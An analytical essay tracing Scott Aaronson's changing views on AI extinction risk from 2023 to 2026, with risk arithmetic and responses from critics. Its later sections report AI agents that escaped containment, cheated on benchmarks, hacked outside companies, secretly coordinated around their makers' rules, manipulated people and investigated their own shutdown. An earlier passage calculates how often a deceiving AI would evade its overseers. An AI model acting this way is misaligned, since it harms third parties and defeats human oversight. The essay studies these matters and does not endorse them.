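Suppose the background risk $b$ is 10% and the risk from AI $a$ is 2%. If AI reduces the background risk by $r$ = 3 percentage points, building it lowers the total risk from 10% to 9%. If $r$ is only 2 points, the total stays at 10%, and the case for proceeding has to rest on AI's other benefits. AI can't remove more background risk than exists, so $r$ can't exceed $b$, and Aaronson's optimism about AI depends on his belief that the other risks are large. Someone who put the background risk at 1% would have to conclude that a 2% risk from AI makes the world more dangerous.

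Aaronson thought that if AI could destroy the world, it could also help rescue it, because it would first go through a stage when it was "really damned impressive" and people could put it to use. That is probably right, but the stage might last twenty years or only a few weeks, and a short one would leave little time to fix the climate.

He also thought refusing a frightening technology could be disastrous. His example was the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 80s. The activists were certain they were saving the world, and in his view they made nuclear power so expensive that people burned more fossil fuel and brought on the climate crisis. But a commenter who lived near West Valley, New York, described a private company that began reprocessing nuclear fuel there in 1966 and stopped by 1972. According to the commenter, the company cut corners on safety, contaminated the site,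 and walked away when the government insisted on safer operation. The cleanup was still going on in 2023. If both accounts are right, the world needed more nuclear power and needed to build it more carefully.

Aaronson's comparison omits that kind of option for AI, which is to proceed later and more slowly. A commenter named Nepeta raised it in answer to his hope that AI would let his children live for millions of years. Nepeta wrote that anyone who wants to live that long might have better odds with brain preservation and slow, careful AI development than with a rush. Nepeta was writing about one person's survival, but the same reasoning applies to a civilization. Even if building AI now is better than never building it, waiting might be better still. Suppose that a ten-year delay, spent on safety, cuts $a$ from 2% to 1%, and that a tenth of the rescues come too late, which cuts $r$ from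 3% to 2.7%. The total risk is then 8.3%, lower than with AI now (9%) or with no AI at all (10%). If the delay brings no extra safety, the total is 9.3%, which is worse than building AI now.

Aaronson might answer that proceeding with extreme caution is already the slow option. He was wary of enforcing anything slower, since restricting a technology takes either government force, as in the War on Drugs, or sustained firings, boycotts and shaming. These are real drawbacks of delay and have to be weighed too.

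### Taking the same gamble again

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Aaronson's nuclear example in March 2023 by comparing invention to betting. He argued that inventing things has been a great bet for humanity, but that a gambler should never stake everything on one bet, however good, and that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

He drew on the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of your money to stake when you expect to bet many times. If a bet pays even money and you win with probability $p$, your wealth grows fastest in the long run when you stake the fraction

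$$f = 2p - 1.$$

With a 98% chance of winning, $f$ is 0.96. Under the rule, you would still hold back 4% of your money so that you could keep betting after a loss. That isn't possible with a risk of extinction, because all of humanity is exposed to it.

The danger becomes clearer with repetition. A civilization that accepts one 2% risk of extinction survives with probability 98%. If it accepts 35 such risks, each independent of the others, its chance of surviving them all is

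$$0.98^{35} \approx 0.49.$$

Accepting a 2% risk of extinction may seem reasonable once, but if people do it for 35 tempting technologies, extinction becomes more likely than not. Aaronson's estimate covers the whole AI race, though, so it doesn't imply a 2% risk for every new GPT. And no one would need to take his Faustian bargain twice, because they would already have the answers. Alexander's argument also seems weaker if other catastrophes are likely anyway. In the example with a 10% background risk, humanity could lose everything even if it refused to build AI.

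Aaronson could also reply that AI research proceeds in steps, and people can stop when one goes badly. That would replace one all-or-nothing bet with a series of smaller ones, provided the early losses are survivable and someone is willing to stop.

### What uncertainty can support

Most of this depends on whether 2% is a reasonable figure, and Aaronson admitted he had little basis for it. He wrote that if he tried to justify it by citing other probabilities, he would end up with "made-up numbers". When Filan asked him in April about the danger, he said that after 25 years in quantum computing he still couldn't predict what that small field would discover in the next few years. He told people that if he were good at forecasting, he'd be a multi-billionaire investor instead of a professor. For the same reason, he refused to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for the coming decades, whether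 utopian or dystopian.

Aaronson said in the comments that his analogies were uncertain but still lowered his probability of doom. The commenter dankane replied that the human example might convince someone pessimistic enough about other dangers that AI was more likely to save civilization than destroy it, but that it didn't come close to justifying 98% confidence. Quill also thought the risk was far higher than 2%, though well short of certain doom, and called the question a mirror in which people see what they bring to it.

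Dankane's point holds up when you work with odds. A 2% probability is odds of 1 to 49. To reach 2%, someone who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, needs evidence 49 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is deadly. Someone who starts at 5%, or 1 to 19, needs evidence only about two and a half times as likely. A loose analogy with human education might be evidence of the weaker kind, but surely not the stronger, so most of Aaronson's 2% must have come from his starting estimate.

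*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023) attacked a cruder argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander took Cowen to be arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He replied that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, but that uncertainty would be no reason to feel safe.

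Past cases don't help much either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument. You also can't list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1% chance, because they aren't equally likely. Alexander himself put the risk at 33%.

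Aaronson commits Cowen's fallacy only in part. He names a probability and wants caution because of it, but he relies on his uncertainty when he compares the good and bad outcomes. Later in March, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause, Aaronson wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that he could imagine a story leading from GPT-5 to the death of all life, and could equally imagine one in which it saved the world. He couldn't see why the first should be a thousand or a million times more likely.

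This is a fair answer to someone who is certain of doom, but it supports only a ratio between the two probabilities, not the size of either. If both outcomes have a 2% chance, most likely neither happens. If both have a 10% chance, the ratio is the same, but building AI now carries five times the risk Aaronson had been willing to accept for all the answers.

### Working on what can be tested

Uncertainty better supports Aaronson's choice of research. By "Reform" alignment he mainly meant a way of working, guided by the external check from data or theory that he thought every science needs. He told Filan that quantum computing had theory long before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning had plenty of data and almost no theory. For decades alignment research had neither, and he compared it to string theory. GPT changed this by giving researchers a system whose misuse they could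 study and try to prevent. He found it ironic that Yudkowsky, who had spent years urging people to join the field, now thought the cause nearly hopeless, while he himself had kept his distance and now thought it a good time to join.

Filan asked what stopping students from cheating with GPT had to do with the fate of humanity. Aaronson replied that if people can't stop GPT from giving advice on making bombs, they can hardly expect to align a superhuman intelligence. He compared this with P versus NP, the open question in his field of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In his view, researchers had solved many problems that lay on any path to an answer, without knowing how long the path was. He argued that if AI develops continuously from GPT to something truly dangerous, safety methods should also develop continuously from today's to the ones people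 will need then.

He added that if there was no such line, there might be less to worry about. Minutes later, he said nearly the opposite, that if AI jumped suddenly from something like GPT to a machine secretly plotting against everyone, he would agree with Yudkowsky that "it sounds like we're doomed". So his programme works only if dangerous abilities arrive gradually. He thought they would, and that people would see AIs lie badly before any lied well. When someone asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it wrote a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson rated its skill at deceit equal to a preschooler's, and expected to be able to watch that skill grow. He also pointed to mathematics, where successive versions of GPT had improved by stages and made mistakes he recognised from grading a thousand exams.

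Barak's doubt about whether such error-prone systems could deceive people almost perfectly supports the same hope. He was willing to discuss a takeover by deception, but he objected to being "Pascal-wagered" into acting on the worst case whatever the evidence. The term refers to Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward should decide how a person lives.

Barak was right that flawed systems make poor conspirators, but how much safety this offers depends on how often a machine slips and how often its overseers notice. Suppose it has to deceive them on 100 separate occasions and gives itself away 1% of the time. Its chance of never slipping is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the overseers notice only half of the slips, its chance of going undetected rises to about 61%. If it slips only once in a thousand occasions, that chance is about 90% even when they notice every slip.

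The systems have also become much more capable since 2023. The evaluation group METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 paper on the measure, reported that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared. He warns that a time horizon doesn't show how long an AI can work independently, and that the error bars are wide. A 50% success rate is also far too low for a secret plot, so Barak's premise still holds for the hardest tasks. But as horizons lengthen, models usually complete tasks that they once completed only half the time. The premise therefore weakens first for short, simple deceptions, which may be enough for an AI to do a good deal of damage.

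### How extreme is extreme caution?

The first commenter under the March post, Shmi, asked how "extreme caution" differed from the regular kind. Aaronson said that it was all relative, and that what he considered extreme caution might look like "reckless abandon" to Yudkowsky. He hoped it would at least resemble what Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, would consider regular caution. This answer shows roughly where he stood among his acquaintances, but it is too vague for a company to follow. He also endorsed a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on planning for artificial general intelligence, and hoped that society would hold the company to it.

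In his February post, Aaronson asked whether wonder and curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until AI did some concrete harm, and suggested a threshold of 0.001% of the harm that people tolerate from everyday machines such as cars and power saws. Roads kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so for cars alone the threshold is about twelve deaths. This is surprisingly strict, but it counts only harm that has already happened, so it suits a product that injures a few people at first and is almost useless against a disaster that comes without smaller ones before it.

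To guard against that kind of disaster, someone would have to choose a stopping point in advance that didn't depend on people dying first. The gradual growth in deceit that Aaronson described to Filan suggests one. A company could commit to stop building larger models once their lies began to get past testers.

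## How Aaronson's position moved between 2023 and 2026

In late March 2023, within a month of Aaronson's advice to proceed, the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Aaronson responded on 30 March in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*. He asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He most strongly criticized people who had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive and now called it dangerous.

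In the comments, Hans Holander repeatedly told Aaronson that GPT was a hoax with no real intelligence. In *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson replied that if Holander was right, there was no reason to pause. He argued that a program that will only ever parrot text could hardly plan to take over the world or help evil people do so, and that a pause would only delay everyone noticing that it was useless. A commenter called De Morgan thought it just as hard to believe that chatbots were both a galactic leap and benign. Aaronson said he believed only that one or the other was true.

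That answers Holander well, but it gives someone who thinks the leap is real no reason to oppose a pause. It also covers only the largest dangers. Another commenter, Tim McCormack, pointed to fake articles clogging search results and scammers imitating voices, neither of which requires a machine that can make plans.

In the same post, Aaronson admitted that he had no belief system for deciding questions as large as whether to pause AI. When intelligent people confidently held opposite views, he could switch between them, much as a viewer can see a Necker cube, an ambiguous line drawing, in either of two orientations. He had "mostly quips, and jokes, and metaphors", and he tried to do right on smaller questions. He added that anyone who disliked the post could treat it as an April Fools' joke.

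The admission fits poorly with his advice of a few weeks earlier, which answered exactly this kind of question. Perhaps proceeding was his default when nobody's argument had convinced him. But a commenter named Tyson argued that this default would become harder to reverse, because pausing a technology once people depend on it is like cutting off the power. He thought the spring of 2023 might be the last time anyone could tolerate a pause.

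### Leaving OpenAI

Aaronson planned to spend a year at OpenAI but stayed about two, and his watermarking scheme was still unused when he left. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that a colleague, Hendrik Kirchner, had implemented and tested it, but that OpenAI's leaders decided against deploying it. They worried mostly that customers would dislike it and move to a competitor that didn't watermark. Aaronson had hoped California would solve this by requiring watermarks from every company, but the state exempted text. Google DeepMind put a similar scheme into its Gemini models but heavily restricted who could check for the mark, so it was of little use to professors who wanted to catch cheating students. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was watermarking the output of its Claude models and that anyone would be able to detect the mark. Aaronson thanked the European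 Union, whose regulations had apparently prompted the decision.

Few safety measures could be easier to adopt than Aaronson's text watermark, which did not have to make the text worse and which he invented while working for OpenAI. Competition still kept it out of the company's products. In 2023 Aaronson had hoped that society would hold OpenAI to its promises of caution, but a competitor eventually promised a watermark anyone could check, apparently to comply with European rules.

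After leaving, Aaronson described the job on *Win-Win*, a podcast hosted by Liv Boeree. He recalled telling Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about his progress on watermarking. Sutskever would encourage him and then ask for a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI to love humanity, which Aaronson didn't have.

In November 2024, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, devoted an episode to the interview, titled *Scott Aaronson Makes Me Think OpenAI's "Safety" Is Fake, Clueless, Reckless and Insane*. Shapira, who counts Aaronson among his biggest intellectual influences, complained that the AI companies had no idea how to make a superintelligence safe and were pushing ahead anyway. He thought the adult response would be to slow down.

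Aaronson would probably accept much of the first half. But he concluded in 2023 that researchers should work on problems they could test, whereas Shapira concludes that companies should stop making the systems more capable until somebody has a theory. The history of the watermark supports Shapira. The company wouldn't risk losing some customers by using a watermark that worked, so it is unlikely to halt its main business because it lacks a measure nobody can define.

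### Before the summer of 2026

Aaronson's estimate of what AI could do kept rising. In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson (2025) reported that GPT-5 had suggested a useful function for a proof. He conceded that the suggestion should have been obvious to the human authors, but thought any mathematician would see why a machine that supplies such missing steps is "a really huge freaking deal".

In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson also described an AI-run future that he would welcome. Machines would take over work that even now needs only a small fraction of people, while most people would go on finding meaning in family, community and art. He agreed that something would be lost, but he would accept this future "in a heartbeat given the realistic alternatives on offer". So he did not regard it as the likely result of continuing on the current course.

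In June 2026 the White House used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its new model, Fable, a few days after customers had started using it. This was an example of the government force Aaronson had worried about in 2023. He thought OpenAI's comparable model was almost certainly capable of any dangerous behaviour people could get from Fable, but the government left OpenAI alone. He called the crackdown capricious and attributed it to Anthropic's refusal to put obedience to the president above its principles. But he was no longer mainly defending AI research against people who wanted to restrict it. He described the regulations Anthropic supported as reasonable and wrote of a "race to dangerous AI" as an established fact.

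### The agents that broke out

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking into other companies by July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the manipulation targeted people. OpenAI gave a public account at the end of July, and an investigation by METR followed in late August. By then it was clear that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

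On 7 August, Aaronson wrote that this was exactly what people had ridiculed the rationalists for predicting. He took it as good news that the agents were so far "merely" trying to cheat on benchmarks they had been given, and had no strange goals of their own. Nobody had died, and no real-world infrastructure had been shut down or destroyed. He hoped the world would take this warning more seriously than earlier ones.

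In March 2023, Aaronson had suggested that AI might arrive as tools that could no more plot against people than Windows 11 can. That is no longer possible, at least for the most capable systems, because agents that secretly coordinate to get around their makers' rules are plotting in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not they experience anything. His other scenario, a desperate war between humans and an alien, hasn't happened either. The agents are closer to the systems Yudkowsky had described all along, which make plans and conceal them without having to be people.

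A goal as trivial as "merely" getting a good score is more worrying in one respect, because it was still enough to lead the agents to attack outside companies. OpenAI presumably wanted agents that could solve the problems, but it got agents that would steal to get the score. In the same way, a student who steals the answers to a test has a normal wish for a good mark, but the teacher set the test so that the student would learn something. The agents' behavior is a small case of the second step in the doom argument, in which a system ends up with a goal that nobody intended.

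However, cheating on a benchmark is a limited goal. An agent that has achieved its score has no obvious reason to seize the world's factories, whereas the machine in the doom argument has a goal it can never fully satisfy. The incidents therefore support Yudkowsky's claim that capable systems will break rules and acquire resources in pursuit of a goal, but they are weaker evidence about a superintelligence's ultimate goals.

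Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien give a fuller and more alarming picture than Aaronson did in August. Drawing on the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, they describe successive "civilizations" of agents that formed in secret, were wiped out, and started again. The agents cheated on tasks, but they also acquired resources, chose leaders, put pressure on one another and investigated their own mortality. The last detail is awkward for Aaronson's reading. Yudkowsky has long argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much once it is off. The agents might also have been imitating human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fear death, but hacking into companies is dangerous even if it is imitation.

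Aaronson had also told Filan in 2023 that people would see AIs deceive badly before any deceived well. The summer's events broadly support that prediction. The agents were caught while the damage was still limited, early enough to serve as a warning. But more than two months passed between the first escapes and OpenAI's public account. Aaronson had expected to watch AIs get better at deceit, which outsiders can't do if the company that owns them reports the evidence late.

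Aaronson also began judging AI by what it had tried to do, not only by the harm it had done. By his own account in August 2026, the agents had killed nobody, so the harm threshold he had proposed in February 2023 still gave no cause for alarm, but he was alarmed anyway. Attempts are a much better guide to a danger that might not begin with a few small accidents.

### What he conceded in September

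*The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published on 15 September, begins with what sceptical computer scientists used to say about AI in 2006. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would burst out of some hacker's basement without warning. They expected that people would first see AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites "in fanatical pursuit of whatever strange goals they have", and AIs solving major mathematical problems, and that it would then be time to panic.

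Aaronson wrote that both kinds of sign had now arrived. A run of AI proofs that summer, in his own field and others, seems to have influenced him at least as much as the escapes did. He described his view as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for late 2026, and then wrote it out as more than two lines of the letter A. He was tired of colleagues who asked to be woken when AI did some particular thing, then named something else once it had. As his own test, he imagined sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years, and he was sure his younger self would have called it the start of the Singularity.

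In the post, Aaronson also answers his friends' question from 2023 about why he didn't seem more "sad and defeated". He now felt it in the pit of his stomach when he put his children to bed and wondered what sort of future they could have.

Aaronson explained his change of mind with a joke about his evangelical neighbours in Texas. People ask how he, a Jew, can get along with Christians who expect him to accept Jesus at the Second Coming or roast in hell. He replies that accepting Jesus only after Jesus returns sounds like a great deal. Similarly, he wrote, nobody has to take Yudkowsky's prophecies on faith any more, because the evidence is on the front page. He changed his mind when he thought such evidence had come, which is consistent with the external check he had asked for in 2023.

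The front page is weaker evidence than the joke suggests, though. It can show that AI has become enormously capable and that agents will break rules, but not that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The sceptics' list also included strange goals, the part most relevant to extinction. Five weeks earlier, in August, Aaronson had taken comfort from their absence, yet he counted the prophecy as fulfilled.

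Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about what the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes would be, and that "you and I were wrong about it". This is a concession about the importance of the problem, and it does not commit him to the view that extinction is nearly certain. He still saw "enormous uncertainty" about what the rest of our lives will look like, and thought the outcome would depend on how well people direct AI's power towards human flourishing. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, goes much further in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

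Aaronson also did not accept the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He mentioned worries about misalignment but did not discuss whether greater intelligence tends to improve a machine's goals. His Pretty Large Angle Thesis is consistent with those worries, since it allows intelligence and goals to diverge widely. He also urged mathematical researchers to move into alignment, as the physicist Mike Winer had done by joining the research centre that Paul Christiano founded. That advice would make little sense if he thought alignment was hopeless.

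Aaronson gave no new probability of extinction to replace the 2% of 2023. He came closest on 7 August, when he wrote that he didn't know whether this was literally our last year alive, but doubted it. That puts the chance for a single year below one half, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the next twenty years. His concession doesn't imply a figure either. AI could be the greatest challenge of our lifetimes because it will change how everyone lives, even if the chance that it kills everyone is small.

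Aaronson might now accept less risk than the 2% he suggested as his Faust parameter in 2023. In August 2026 he asked himself whether he would even want the solution to P versus NP if getting it meant the end of mathematics as something people do and pass on to their children. If the answers were worth half as much to him as before, the most risk he would accept in his Faustian bargain would fall to about 1%.

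In his later posts, Aaronson is still both thrilled and frightened. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported that an AI had proved a conjecture his wife had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her. In November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that recent AI results had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that another had raised it to 96%. He gave no probability for humanity's survival. He prayed that "this terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world that he and his children would be glad to inhabit.

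### Gowers and Pinker

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, started from a position much like Aaronson's 2023 position and now favours a pause. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he wrote that he could not say whether the probability of extinction was tiny, medium or close to 1, and that this was itself quite worrying. He split it into three parts: that AI will have wants, that these will include wanting to kill us, and that it will be able to do so. He put the first at almost 100% and the second at medium, and was least sure about the third. The overall risk is the product of the three. If the second is 50%, for example, a 10% chance that AI could succeed makes the total about 5%, while an 80% chance makes it about 40%. One of his "slightly desperate" reasons for not putting the second part higher is close to a thought of Aaronson's, that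 intelligent systems may naturally develop something like morality. But he observed that morality tends to evolve among agents of roughly equal power, and that strong societies have treated weak ones very badly. He also compared AI to a nuclear reactor, in which a small change can turn a controlled reaction into an explosion, so it is too dangerous to find the safe point by trial and error. He did not think getting fusion power or cures for disease somewhat sooner was worth a reasonable chance of extinction. Aaronson felt a similar uncertainty in 2023 and took it as a reason to proceed, but Gowers's conclusion seems sounder if a pause would mostly delay the benefits, since extinction would be permanent.

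The psychologist Steven Pinker remains unconvinced. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He puts it under the heading "Really? Really?" and notes that 2027, the forecast's most likely year, was about six weeks away, although the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate, which Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, then called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker is right that such a detailed story is unlikely to come true as written, but the danger doesn't depend on any one story. His older argument, from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*,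 makes a more interesting comparison with Aaronson's. Pinker argued that being clever is different from wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, so a machine that people design need not have it. Aaronson had instead taken comfort from the idea that intelligence and good goals tend to go together. But the agents that escaped in 2026 had no evolutionary history of fighting for dominance, and they still broke into other companies' computers to get a better score.
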